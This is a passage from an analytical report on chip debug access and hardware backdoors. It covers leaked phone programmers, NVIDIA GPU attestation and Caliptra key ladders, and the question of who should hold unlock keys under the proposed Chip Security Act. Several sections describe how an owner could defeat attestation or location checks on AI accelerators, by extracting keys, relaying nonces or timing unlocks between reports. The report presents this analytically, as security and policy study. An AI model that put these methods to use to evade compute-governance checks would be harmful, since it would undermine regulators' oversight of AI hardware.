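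Nobody can recall the copies of a leaked programmer, and its signature stays valid. A phone maker that had planned ahead could burn fuses to make phones reject old programmers, but it would need to deliver that change to every phone already sold, and a thief with a stolen phone wouldn't install it.

Apple's engineers work on development iPhones, whose fuses put the chip in a less restricted state than in the phones customers buy. Some of these development phones left the factories in China and reached collectors and security researchers. The news site Motherboard reported in 2019 that they sold for thousands of dollars, and that researchers had used them to study the software of the Secure Enclave, the coprocessor that protects an iPhone's keys.

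A development iPhone can't unlock anyone else's phone, but its software is largely the same as an ordinary iPhone's, so an attacker can look for flaws on the open phone and exploit them on a closed one. Plin needed an unlocked RP2350 for much the same reason. The chip correctly relies on its own fuses, and the failure was in Apple's control over the factories. Apple can ask for a stolen phone back, but it can't burn the remaining fuses in one that the holder keeps offline, and it can't take back what researchers have already learned. Apple now lends special research phones to approved researchers, so it at least knows who has them.

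### Judging a hidden feature

Calling something a backdoor combines several separate questions, and the answers differ a lot between these cases.

| Case | Who could use it | Is there a secret? | Does one secret open every unit? | Trace of use | Disclosed to customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProASIC3 | Anyone who could reach the JTAG port | 128-bit key | Yes, in four product families | None reported | No, and Actel denied that readback existed |
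| Apple registers | Attackers who could already change kernel memory | No, only knowledge of the registers | No secret needed on five chip generations | None reported in the hardware; the attackers cleaned up the software | No |
| FM11RF08S | Anyone with the card for some minutes | 48-bit key | Yes | None reported | No |
| ESP32 | Software that usually controls the chip already | No | No secret needed on any ESP32 | None reported | No |
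| PSP battery | Anyone holding the console | A reserved serial number | Yes, on the early models | Only what the user installs | No |
| Qualcomm programmers | Anyone with the phone and the right file | A signed file | Often every phone with the same processor and signing key | Only what the user changes | The mode was widely known, but the files were meant for repairers |
| Development iPhones | Whoever holds one | No, the phone is already open | It opens no other phone | None on other phones | No |

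The ProASIC3 and the Fudan card are the most serious cases. Each had a single undisclosed key that opened every unit, and anyone with the key could use it without earlier access to the customer's system. The ESP32 is the least serious case because its commands usually give whoever runs them no new capabilities.

Protecting an undocumented feature with a secret key can reflect well or badly on the maker. The key makes the feature harder for outsiders to use, whereas an unprotected feature, such as Apple's registers, is open to everyone who learns about it. But somebody presumably holds the key, and customers can't find out who. Giving each chip a different key would have limited the damage in the ProASIC3 and Fudan cases.

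None of these features is known to leave a permanent record of its use, whereas OpenTitan's move to RMA does because it burns fuses. If someone else has had a ProASIC3 for a week, neither its owner nor an inspector can tell whether that person copied the design.

Customers can plan for debug access that the manufacturer discloses, even though disclosure doesn't make it safe. Caliptra's production unlock can give as much access to a chip as most of the features in the table, but its designers published how it works, so a buyer can ask who holds the keys or demand a way to lock out the maker. Actel said the ProASIC3 had no readback path, so its customers had no reason to ask how to close one.

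### Why intent is hard to read from a circuit

The tests leave out intent because the circuit seldom shows it. A factory needs to read and change everything inside a chip, and a spy wants to do the same, so the same wires would serve both. A secret key doesn't show intent either, because a responsible maker adds one to keep thieves out of its test interface, and a dishonest maker would add one to keep the access for itself.

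Researchers can also misread what they find. Kaspersky's experts had working attack code and still mistook an error-correcting code for a secret hash.

Even when a feature is clearly deliberate, the company selling the chip may not have chosen to include it. Errata Security notes that chip makers often buy their JTAG circuits from other companies and may not know everything those circuits can do. Graham thought it very unlikely that a foundry could add a complicated function to someone else's design, but much easier for it to enable one the designer had meant to leave off. A researcher examining the finished chip would see the same open test interface whether the designer or the foundry had enabled it. A capable saboteur would also want the work to look like a forgotten debugging feature, so that appearance is little evidence against sabotage.

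People and records would provide better evidence of intent than the chip, which doesn't show who asked for the function, who received the key, or whether anyone used it on a customer's device. In the ProASIC3 case, the most damaging evidence against Actel was its own publicly available sales literature.

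## Debug access in AI accelerators and how a remote party can check it

Most public knowledge of debug locks comes from cheap microcontrollers and older processors, because researchers can buy them, break them and publish the results. There is little public information about data-center AI accelerators, and it comes mainly from their makers. Customers usually have to rely on an accelerator's own attestation to find out whether its debug access is open.

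### What NVIDIA has published

Since the H100, NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have had a confidential-computing mode, which is meant to keep a customer's data on a rented GPU hidden from the cloud company. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) mention JTAG once, to say that the GPU disables it in this mode. They don't explain what JTAG can reach when the mode is off, whether NVIDIA can reopen it, or what proof that would take. They also put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, so their statement doesn't cover an attacker who uses a laser on the chip.

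NVIDIA lists three modes for the H100. With confidential computing off, it's an ordinary GPU. With it on, internal firewalls are active and the performance counters are off because they can leak what a program is doing. The third mode, DevTools, turns the counters back on so developers can find out why their code is slow.

It isn't clear what else DevTools mode exposes. The white paper says the encryption paths keep working. A copy of NVIDIA slides, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, lists the protections as off, with the driver only following the same code paths. Both could be true if the encryption runs while the firewalls are off, but a customer should treat a GPU in DevTools mode as unprotected.

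Whoever runs the server can choose the mode, and the choice takes effect at the next reset. In the full mode, the driver blocks all work until the customer or the attestation software sets a "ready" bit, but in DevTools mode the bit is set automatically. NVIDIA warns that a GPU in DevTools mode will fail attestation, but a customer who skips attestation could run a whole job on it without noticing anything wrong.

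In the best outside study, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues could modify only the driver's kernel module, the one open-source part of the system, and pieced together the rest from patents, talks and experiments. They couldn't establish which of the GPU's internal security processors produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA names one in its patents and another in a presentation. They consider the difference harmless to users, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. It matters more for debug access, because an outsider who doesn't know which processor signs the report can't check how the maker has locked that processor.

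Gu and colleagues also note that the GPU doesn't encrypt its memory and relies on access controls to protect it. Debug access that bypassed those controls would presumably expose the customer's model and data in readable form.

NVIDIA's public documents don't establish whether a production H100 has an authenticated unlock, whether one key would unlock many chips, or what happens to the device's secrets when a faulty GPU is returned.

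### Which chips contain Caliptra

Caliptra's debug rules are public, but it's hard to find out which accelerators follow them. CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips. This means the companies have committed to building it in, which is weaker evidence than a shipping product.

*Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post, reports "broad adoption" but names no chip (Bryankel, 2025). In a list of conference talks from August, the speakers on Caliptra and related projects come from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA, but the list doesn't identify an accelerator that contains Caliptra (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). Axiado names a product line that offers Caliptra 1.0, but those chips control servers and aren't accelerators.

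Caliptra's size is unlikely to be an obstacle to including it in an AI accelerator. Bryankel reports 1,640,145 logic gates for the complete subsystem. At four transistors per gate, that is less than 0.01% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, though the count excludes Caliptra's memories.

To know how a chip's debug access works, a buyer also needs to know which version of Caliptra it has. Caliptra 2.0 added debug unlock, and CHIPS Alliance's roadmap lists that version under April 2025, over a year after 1.0. A chip with version 1.0 can report its debug state, but its vendor has to design the unlock and may not publish the design.

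### Memory stacks and chiplets

An accelerator contains several pieces of silicon in one package. The processor die sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which another company usually makes. NVIDIA's Blackwell joins two processor dies into one GPU. Each piece needs its own tests before and after assembly.

The memory stacks have a test port based on IEEE 1500, a standard for testing one block inside a larger chip. A tester can use this port to run the memory's self-test, read its temperature and replace a broken connection with a spare. The port normally connects to the processor die, so access to the processor's test logic may also give access to the memory's. The memory standard also provides a direct-access port for the memory maker's own tests. How the accelerator's designer wires the package determines whether outsiders can reach that second port.

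IEEE 1838, from 2019, covers stacked dies. Each die has a test port facing the die below and can have another facing the die above, so the tester reaches the upper dies by passing data through the lower ones. The bottom die is therefore a natural place for a lock. But both IEEE standards mainly describe how test data travels and let the designer decide who may send it.

Version 2.0 of UCIe, a standard for connecting chiplets (small dies that work together as one chip), added a shared system for testing, monitoring and debugging in 2024. With it, one port can serve chiplets from several companies. This makes faults easier to find, but a mistake in one company's access controls could expose another company's chiplet.

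Accelerator makers rarely publish which debug ports stay usable in a finished product. This gap in the evidence matters because a customer's model sits unencrypted in the GPU's memory.

### Diagnostics and repair

Some privileged testing happens outside the factory. Before NVIDIA takes back a faulty data-center GPU, it generally asks for the log from its field diagnostic, a test program that the server's operator runs with the normal driver unloaded. NVIDIA hasn't published what hardware access the program uses. It may use only the access an ordinary driver has, so its existence isn't evidence of an open debug port.

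Programs like this tend to spread. Repairers of NVIDIA's gaming cards have for years shared leaked copies of MATS, an internal memory tester that helps them find a bad memory chip. A memory tester gives much less access than a tool that can read a key, but the leak shows that NVIDIA, like the phone makers, can lose control of its service tools.

US export rules bar sales of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 in China, so owners there can't openly send a broken one back to the company for repair. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing such chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. The work included testing software and fixing circuit boards and memory. Nothing in the report suggests that the repairers could open a debug port or had extracted a key.

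The trade still matters when estimating the cost of an attack. A GPU that is too damaged to train a model may still have a working root of trust, and repair shops have a steady supply of such GPUs. An attacker could then practice on chips that cost much less than the $30,000 each assumed earlier for new accelerators.

### Five ways to report debug access

A remote party can't probe the debug port, so it needs a report in an agreed format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, published such a format in 2025 as RFC 9711, *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*. It defines a debug-status claim, `dbgstat`, with five values. The last column of the table gives a rough match from the chips described earlier.

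| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, enabled | Some debug facility is open now, even if only the maker's hardware diagnostics | An OpenTitan chip in RMA |
| 1, disabled | Everything is closed now, but may have been open a minute ago | A port that someone used and closed without a restart |
| 2, disabled since boot | Everything has been closed since the chip started | A locked Texas Instruments processor whose customer holds an unlock key |
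| 3, disabled permanently | Only the manufacturer can open it | An OpenTitan chip in PROD |
| 4, disabled fully and permanently | Nobody can open it | An OpenTitan chip in PROD_END |

Each level includes the guarantees of the levels below it. The name of value 3, "disabled permanently", is misleading, because a chip can correctly report it even if the manufacturer can still re-enable debug access. A Caliptra chip in PROD_END with working unlock keys could report value 3 at most, and only if the vendor hadn't given any of those keys to customers.

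The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, written for data-center devices, makes the debug claim mandatory. Its example gives the claim the value 2 with the comment "disabled", but 1 means "disabled" and 2 means "disabled since boot". An engineer who copied the example for a chip that checks only the current state would be claiming that debug had been disabled since boot, which the chip had not checked.

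Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* describes the field as the debug status of the hardware, but its value is "disabled-since-boot" for production software images and "enabled" for debug images. The value seems to depend on the software image, so a customer shouldn't treat it as evidence of a JTAG port's state.

DICE, a Trusted Computing Group method for building a chip's identity in layers, reports the chip's debug state in a certificate extension. The extension has flags for unusual states, including "not configured", "not secure", "recovery" and "debug". The debug flag is a single bit, so it can't show who can reopen the debug port. The Open Compute Project allows this extension in the certificate for the chip's signing key but doesn't require it.

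NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* uses the IETF's name for the debug-status field but only two of its values, enabled and disabled. NVIDIA's verification software produces these claims after examining the GPU's report, which contains 64 measurements (hashes of firmware and settings). NVIDIA's one-line description of the field doesn't specify which measurements determine its value. If "disabled" has the IETF's meaning, the customer learns only that the debug facilities are disabled now, not whether they were enabled earlier or whether NVIDIA could enable them later.

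### One token, two decisions

Suppose a hospital rents a single H100 and wants to process patient data on it without the cloud company seeing the data. The hospital's software sends a new random number to the GPU, gets back a signed report and passes it to NVIDIA's verification service. The service returns an overall token and a separate one for each device.

The hospital first checks the signature on the overall token. It then hashes the GPU's token and compares the result with the hash in the overall token, so that nobody can swap in a token for a different GPU. The GPU's token and the overall result contain these values, among others:

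| Field | Value | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | true | NVIDIA's checks passed |
| `eat_nonce` | The number the hospital sent | The report is new |
| `ueid` | A device number on the hospital's list | It comes from the expected GPU |
| Certificate chain status | valid | NVIDIA certified this GPU and hasn't revoked it |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | true | The GPU's key signed the report |
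| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match` | true | The firmware identity in the certificate matches the report |
| `measres` | success | Firmware and settings match NVIDIA's reference values |
| `secboot` | true | Secure boot is on |
| `dbgstat` | disabled | Debug access is closed now |

The hospital accepts the token. Its main worry is a curious administrator at the cloud company, and the token is reasonable evidence that no such person has enabled debug access. If an administrator had started the GPU in DevTools mode, attestation would have failed and the hospital would not have sent its data.

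If a government agency gets the same token and its policy is that not even NVIDIA may be able to open the chip, it needs the equivalent of value 4. "Disabled" is compatible with values 1 to 4, and NVIDIA's format has no way to specify which one applies. The agency therefore has to refuse, even though every field is correct.

Switching to another company's verifier would do little to reduce dependence on NVIDIA. Intel offers one, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service. Customers can run the check themselves with NVIDIA's open-source tool, but Gu and colleagues describe how this still depends on NVIDIA for the reference values and the list of revoked certificates.

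### If the reporting processor is open

A remote party can trust a debug status flag only if it can trust the firmware that sets it. An attacker with debug access to the processor that prepares the report can pause the processor, change "enabled" to "disabled" in its memory, and let it sign the report. The signature is genuine, so the remote party can't tell that the flag was changed.

Caliptra makes this harder by deriving its signing keys from the debug state. Each key depends on the one before it, an arrangement often called a key ladder. Let C₀ be the secret behind the chip's second identity, which includes the buyer's random bits. CHIPS Alliance describes the next step, which in simplified form is

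C₁ = HMAC(C₀, firmware hash, security state, owner's key hash)

The security state covers the life cycle and whether debug access is open. The boot code generates a key pair from C₁ and uses the second identity's key to sign a certificate for it. That certificate records the security state and the firmware hash. The first firmware then computes

C₂ = HMAC(C₁, hash of the main firmware)

and passes on C₂ but not C₁.

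With Caliptra, as with OpenTitan, a chip that starts with debug access open gets different keys from the ones it gets when locked. Caliptra's certificate also records that debug access was open. The attacker can still change the flag in the report, but the report's signature will lead back to a certificate that shows the chip was open. To forge a report that passes the check, the attacker would need either the locked chip's key or the key that signs the certificates, and Caliptra keeps both in a hardware store that software can't read.

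An official production unlock already wipes the device secret at the bottom of the ladder. The recorded state is more useful for debug features that leave the secret in place, because the remote party can use it to learn why the key has changed.

The ladder takes the security state as an input, and CHIPS Alliance lists a glitch on that input as a threat, with "environmental monitoring and protection" as the only countermeasure. Like OpenTitan's keys, the ladder does not detect a fault that opens a port without changing the input. Caliptra also depends on the rest of the chip for measurements of other firmware. Its threat table includes false measurements from the rest of the chip but gives no countermeasure for them.

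According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 similarly measures its first firmware and certain security fuses, then derives its attestation key from the results. This is better than a debug flag alone, but NVIDIA hasn't published which fuses the chip measures. A temporary unlock might not burn any fuse, and the key would then change only if it also depended on the live debug state.

### Stolen keys

Every step in the key ladder is public except the secret at the bottom, so anyone who has that secret can compute the locked chip's key without the chip and sign anything with it. The loss of Intel's keys showed that this risk isn't purely theoretical.

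An attacker may have stolen the device secret long before the report, perhaps in the factory or under a previous owner. CHIPS Alliance specifies an expiry date of December 31, 9999 for the certificate of the chip's factory identity. A stolen secret therefore stays useful until somebody discovers the theft and revokes the certificate.

The buyer's random bits guard against a thief at the factory, but they don't protect a remote party from the buyer. CHIPS Alliance assumes that nobody can extract the bits after the buyer programs them, but a determined owner has the chip, the time and a motive to try. CHIPS Alliance also concedes that the method fails against someone who reads the fuses later, for example while the chip is away for repair.

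The damage from one stolen key depends heavily on what the remote party checks. Suppose an owner has 10,000 GPUs and extracts the attestation key from one. If the remote party checks only that each report comes from a genuine NVIDIA GPU, the owner can use that key to sign reports for all 10,000. If the remote party has a list of device numbers and requires a report from each, the key works for only one GPU, and the owner has to repeat the extraction 9,999 times to cover the rest. Keeping such a list costs almost nothing compared with better hardware.

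An attacker may be able to pass the check without extracting anything, by forwarding the verifier's random number to a locked GPU in another room and returning its report as though it came from the unlocked one. The random number proves that the report is new, but not which GPU will do the work. NVIDIA's driver deals with this for a tenant by setting up an encrypted session with the GPU and getting the report through that session. Anyone who receives only the finished report needs another way to connect it to the machine.

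### The dies that don't report

Under IETF rules, a part of a device doesn't inherit the debug status of the whole device, so the recipient must not assume that debug is off in a part because it's off in the whole. Each part has to report its debug status separately, even if one debug facility covers the entire chip.

NVIDIA applies this idea to each chip. *nvSwitch Claims* includes a `dbgstat` field for the switches that connect GPUs. Hopper's protected multi-GPU mode uses eight GPUs and four switches, so a careful verifier needs to check 12 debug statuses. Checking only the GPUs would be a serious mistake, because traffic between them is unencrypted in this mode and a switch with debug access enabled could presumably expose it. Blackwell can encrypt that traffic.

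The token's coverage inside the GPU package is much less clear. It has one debug field, and NVIDIA doesn't explain whether "disabled" covers both processor dies in a Blackwell GPU. The token has no separate entry for the memory stacks, so a memory maker's test port could be open while the processor was locked, without changing any value in the hospital's table.

The main processor also needs checking, because the hospital's software runs there and decrypts the data before sending it to the GPU. Intel therefore treats an attestation of the GPU alone as incomplete. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026), still a draft in May 2026, proposes a common format for checking Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs together on Microsoft's cloud.

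The IETF warns that if a device sends its parts' reports side by side, an attacker can replace a bad part's report with a good one from another device. Putting the part's signed report inside the device's own signed report prevents this.

### After the report

An attestation describes one moment. The owner can send a perfect report at noon and unlock the chip at five past.

The hospital has some protection because it stays connected. Changing the GPU's confidential-computing mode requires a reset, which destroys the keys of the encrypted session. The easy attack is for the cloud company to restart the GPU in DevTools mode halfway through the job, but that would break the session, and the hospital would have to attest the GPU again. This doesn't catch an attack that opens the port without a reset.

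A remote party that only collects reports from time to time is worse off. Suppose an owner keeps a chip unlocked for one hour a day, and the verifier asks for a report at one random moment each day. The chance of catching the chip unlocked at least once in 30 days is

1 − (23/24)^30 ≈ 72%

This assumes that the owner has to answer immediately. If he has ten minutes, he can restart the chip with debug access closed, truthfully report "disabled since boot", and then unlock the chip again.

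IETF's format has fields that would expose the restart. The boot seed changes every time the device starts, and the boot count is the number of starts so far. If two reports have the same boot seed and the later one has the value "disabled since boot", debug access was closed for the whole time between them, provided the chip's reports are accurate. If Monday's report has a boot count of 41 and Tuesday's has 43, the chip went through all of session 42 without reporting. The verifier also doesn't know what happened in session 41 after Monday's report.

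The Open Compute Project makes both fields optional and describes its optional fields as typically impossible to verify. NVIDIA's GPU tokens contain neither field and don't distinguish "disabled" from "disabled since boot". Two tokens issued a day apart, both reporting debug as disabled, are therefore evidence only about those two moments, and debug could have been enabled for most of the day between them.

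## Who holds the unlock keys and what a regulator can rely on

A hospital that rents one GPU mainly fears its cloud company, so it can reasonably let NVIDIA keep whatever unlock keys exist. A government that wants chips to help enforce its rules also has to worry about the chip's maker. A manufacturer-held override is any way for the maker to reopen access or bypass protections after sale. The maker, a thief who has copied its keys, or a state that can give it orders could use the override to switch off the enforcement feature or make it report false results.

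There are precedents for both the theft of a manufacturer's keys and a government order to help unlock a device. In 2023 a ransomware gang published private keys that the computer maker MSI used to sign firmware. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled how far such orders can go.

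A foreign buyer fears instead that another country might use the same keys to spy on the buyer's chips or shut them down.

### What an override could change

Location tracking is the feature closest to use. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, relaying a Reuters report, describes an NVIDIA tool that relies on the GPU's confidential-computing features and on the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server sends a random number and gets a signed answer 10 milliseconds later, the signal traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the signer is within 1,000 kilometers. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look nearer. The verifier has to allow for the time the GPU takes to sign, and each millisecond of uncertainty in that time adds 100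 kilometers to the possible distance.

However, the delay shows only where the signing key is. An owner who extracted a GPU's attestation key through a debug port could put it in a cheap computer near the server and run the GPU in a prohibited country. Forwarding the random number to the distant GPU, which works against ordinary attestation, would help the owner less because it adds delay. The location check therefore works quite well as long as nobody can extract the key.

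To report its workload, the chip might count its operations or keep a record of a training run. Someone with debug access to the processor that keeps the record could edit it before the chip signs it, without needing to extract a key.

Licensing gives the most power to whoever holds the keys. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, proposed "offline licensing", in which a chip would need a signed license that expires to keep working. An owner with an override could keep the license from expiring. The issuer could disable the chip without any connection to it by not renewing the license. A foreign buyer could fairly call that a kill switch, whereas a location report only reveals information.

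### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less powerful AI chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The US government had allowed sales to resume only about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the Chinese regulator's announcement of the summons. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and a claim by unnamed American AI experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. It told NVIDIA to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents. The announcement included no technical evidence that the H20 had vulnerabilities or backdoors.

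A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the likely fines at no more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The greater threat was a formal cybersecurity review. Micron, an American memory maker, failed one in May 2023, less than two months after it began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products.

On the same day, NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at American policymakers as much as at Beijing. In it, NVIDIA argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure and would help hackers, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA considers phone features such as remote wipe different because they are optional software that the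 user controls.

NVIDIA's denial covers remote control without the user's knowledge and doesn't mention debug ports or returned chips, so it could be true even if NVIDIA holds a key that opens the debug port of a chip on a laboratory bench. NVIDIA's argument against single points of failure also applies to a shared unlock key, although someone who stole the key would still need physical access to the chip. A regulator can't rely much on a tool that the owner can switch off.

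NVIDIA's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for wiretaps. The government planned to split each chip's key between two federal agencies, so that neither could eavesdrop alone. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way for users to block this access. Each conversation began with a field that let the government recover the key, and the receiving chip checked this field with a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then talk without the government being able to recover the key. NVIDIA cites Clipper to show that government access endangers users, but Blaze's attack is better evidence that owners with time and physical possession can defeat a control meant to restrict them.

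### The Chip Security Act

American officials want location checks because smuggled chips pass through many companies and countries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has few people to trace them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes enforcement as almost impossible with the bureau's resources.

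The Chip Security Act has become much looser since lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. In its first form, Rep. Huizenga's office's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to none in March 2026, as wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered another version in June as an addition to the House's annual defense bill. It would give the department a year, and any of these could satisfy it:

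- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another entity the department trusts, that every chip is accounted for
- location checks by signal delay, using a trusted server
- any other method that the department judges good enough

The June text never mentions debug access, but several of its details bear on unlock keys. An American company that vouches for its chips must keep control of their operation, repair and disposal, which would keep the chips away from repair shops that might extract keys. The department may require companies to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to "spoof" or "falsify" a check. Within two years, it must also study how easily owners could defeat stronger mechanisms and what doing so at scale would cost them. Cost at scale is the right thing to study for a debug unlock, because it depends heavily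 on how many chips one key opens.

The June text of the act does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. But it does not forbid the department from requiring them, and it leaves the government's other enforcement powers unchanged, so a Chinese buyer might not find it very reassuring. Without required hardware changes, the first location checks would probably rely on the debug locks that chips already have.

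The text exempts ordinary processors and network switches. That makes sense for tracking GPUs, but a regulator who later wanted reports on workloads would need to trust those parts too.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Senators had planned since July to put it in their defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). Support grew in November after a spy scandal involving access to NVIDIA's chips (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the final defense package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed from a lawmaker before the package's release. He had not signaled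 support before, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). The final wording may differ from the June text.

The industry's objection was mostly that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replied that prototypes already run on H100s, and that the industry was opposing deployment for lack of proof that only deployment could provide. NVIDIA's representatives apparently agreed that the technology could work. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a cosponsor of the bill, recalled their reaction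 as "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company didn't comment.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, NVIDIA announced on November 30 that it will make its Fleet Intelligence tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, covers more than 100,000 GPUs and supplies records for BIS audits. The announcement is consistent with the August 2025 statement because the tool isn't a kill switch. But NVIDIA had contrasted hardware controls with optional software under the user's control, and for these customers the software will no longer be optional.

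Beijing objected to the chip bills in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It had also been suspicious of the location tool from the start. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that software experts told Reuters a chip can report its location without becoming less secure. They are probably right about the software, but that doesn't tell a buyer who else can get into the chip.

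### What the policy proposals assume about the maker

Researchers who want chips to do more than report their location have to decide how far to trust the manufacturer. Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argue in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that on-chip controls need neither secret monitoring of users nor hardware back doors. They distinguish between owners with little reason to attack the controls, those who would attack only if they expected to go undetected, and those who would attack openly.

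A cautious owner won't use an unlock if every use leaves a public trace, even if he could get the key. An owner who attacks openly doesn't mind the trace, so the design has to stop him outright or make the attack cost more than the chips are worth.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design meant to rely less on the maker. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would check how the owner uses the accelerator and enforce rules that the parties have agreed and can update. Its design would be open source so that rival governments could study it.

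With this arrangement, a debug key for the accelerator might do less damage, provided the guarantee processor can observe and block the accelerator's data from outside. A debug key for the guarantee processor would defeat the whole system. The ability to change that processor's rules would be enough to do the same, so the update key is as important as any debug key. The enclosure also makes repair harder, because opening it for repair looks the same as an attack.

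A maker that signs the firmware for ordinary chips could also write a version that reports a false location or stops working on a certain date. It would take effect only if the owner installed it, but an owner who refused would miss security fixes. The maker would keep this power even if the debug port were permanently closed.

### Five ways to hold the keys

| Who can unlock | Who can cheat | Chips one stolen key opens | Is use visible? | Repair |
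|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker alone | The maker, or a state that controls it | Every chip that accepts the key | Only if the chip or the maker records it | Easiest |
| The owner alone | The owner | All of that owner's chips, if they share a key | Only to the owner | The maker has to ask the owner |
| Maker and owner together | The two of them in collusion | None | To both | The owner can refuse or lose the key |
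| Several joint signers | Any group big enough to sign | None | To those who sign | Slow, and a required signer can block it |
| Nobody (permanent closure) | Nobody, through this route | There is no key | There is nothing to see | Software tests, or opening the package |

The first arrangement works well when both the regulator and the buyer trust the maker. Neither condition holds very well for NVIDIA's GPUs in China. Faisal reports that Senator Jim Banks accused the company in December of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat an earlier chip bill. Any maker that profits from a sale also has some reason not to investigate closely where the chip went.

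Owner control of the unlock keys protects a buyer from foreign interference, but it is useless to a regulator who wants to check on that buyer. Texas Instruments' customers have this control because they sign their own unlock certificates. The arrangement is right for a car maker that wants to protect its products from thieves.

Among products on sale, some Microchip FPGAs come closest to shared control. The design software for Microchip's PolarFire chips lets customers leave factory test access open, protect it with a passkey of their choice, or close it permanently. If they set a passkey, Microchip can test a returned chip only with their cooperation. This is a considerable improvement on the ProASIC3, which came from a company Microchip later bought and had a hidden shared key. But customers still have to take Microchip's word that the setting blocks every route into the chip, much as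 ProASIC3 customers had to trust that chip's maker.

Sharing control of unlocks between the maker and the owner addresses a buyer's distrust of the maker. It does little for a regulator, because the maker and the owner may both want the chip to pass, so the regulator needs unlocks to require its signature too.

Suppose the maker, the owner and a regulator each hold a key, and each has a 5% chance of losing control of it during the chips' life. With one keyholder, the chance that someone can misuse the unlock is 5%. If the chip accepts any two of the three signatures, the chance falls to

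3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If all three have to sign, the probability is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. But if each signer also has a 5% chance of closing down or refusing to cooperate, the probability that the chips can't be repaired under this rule is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

These figures make accepting any two of the three signatures look attractive, but they assume that the signers fail independently, and a maker and a regulator in the same country don't. Under that rule, an American maker and an American agency could unlock a chip without its Chinese owner's consent, and the maker and the owner could unlock it without the agency's. The rule is therefore a poor one here, because the owner and the regulator each need a veto, and the maker's signature matters less than theirs.

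Caliptra could apparently support two signers without new hardware. Its boot code requires an ECDSA signature and an ML-DSA signature on each unlock, and the check doesn't require the same person to hold both private keys. A vendor could give one key to the owner and the other to a regulator. The owner and regulator would have to exchange public keys before the factory burned the fuses, so this would only work for chips made to order. Splitting the keys would also give up the protection the second algorithm was meant to provide, because if someone broke ECDSA, the holder of the ML-DSA key could unlock the chip alone.

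### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose a company owns 100,000 accelerators and returns 2% of them to the maker each year. (The 2% is an assumption, chosen to give the maker plenty of legitimate work.) The maker would unlock 2,000 chips a year, or about eight every working day.

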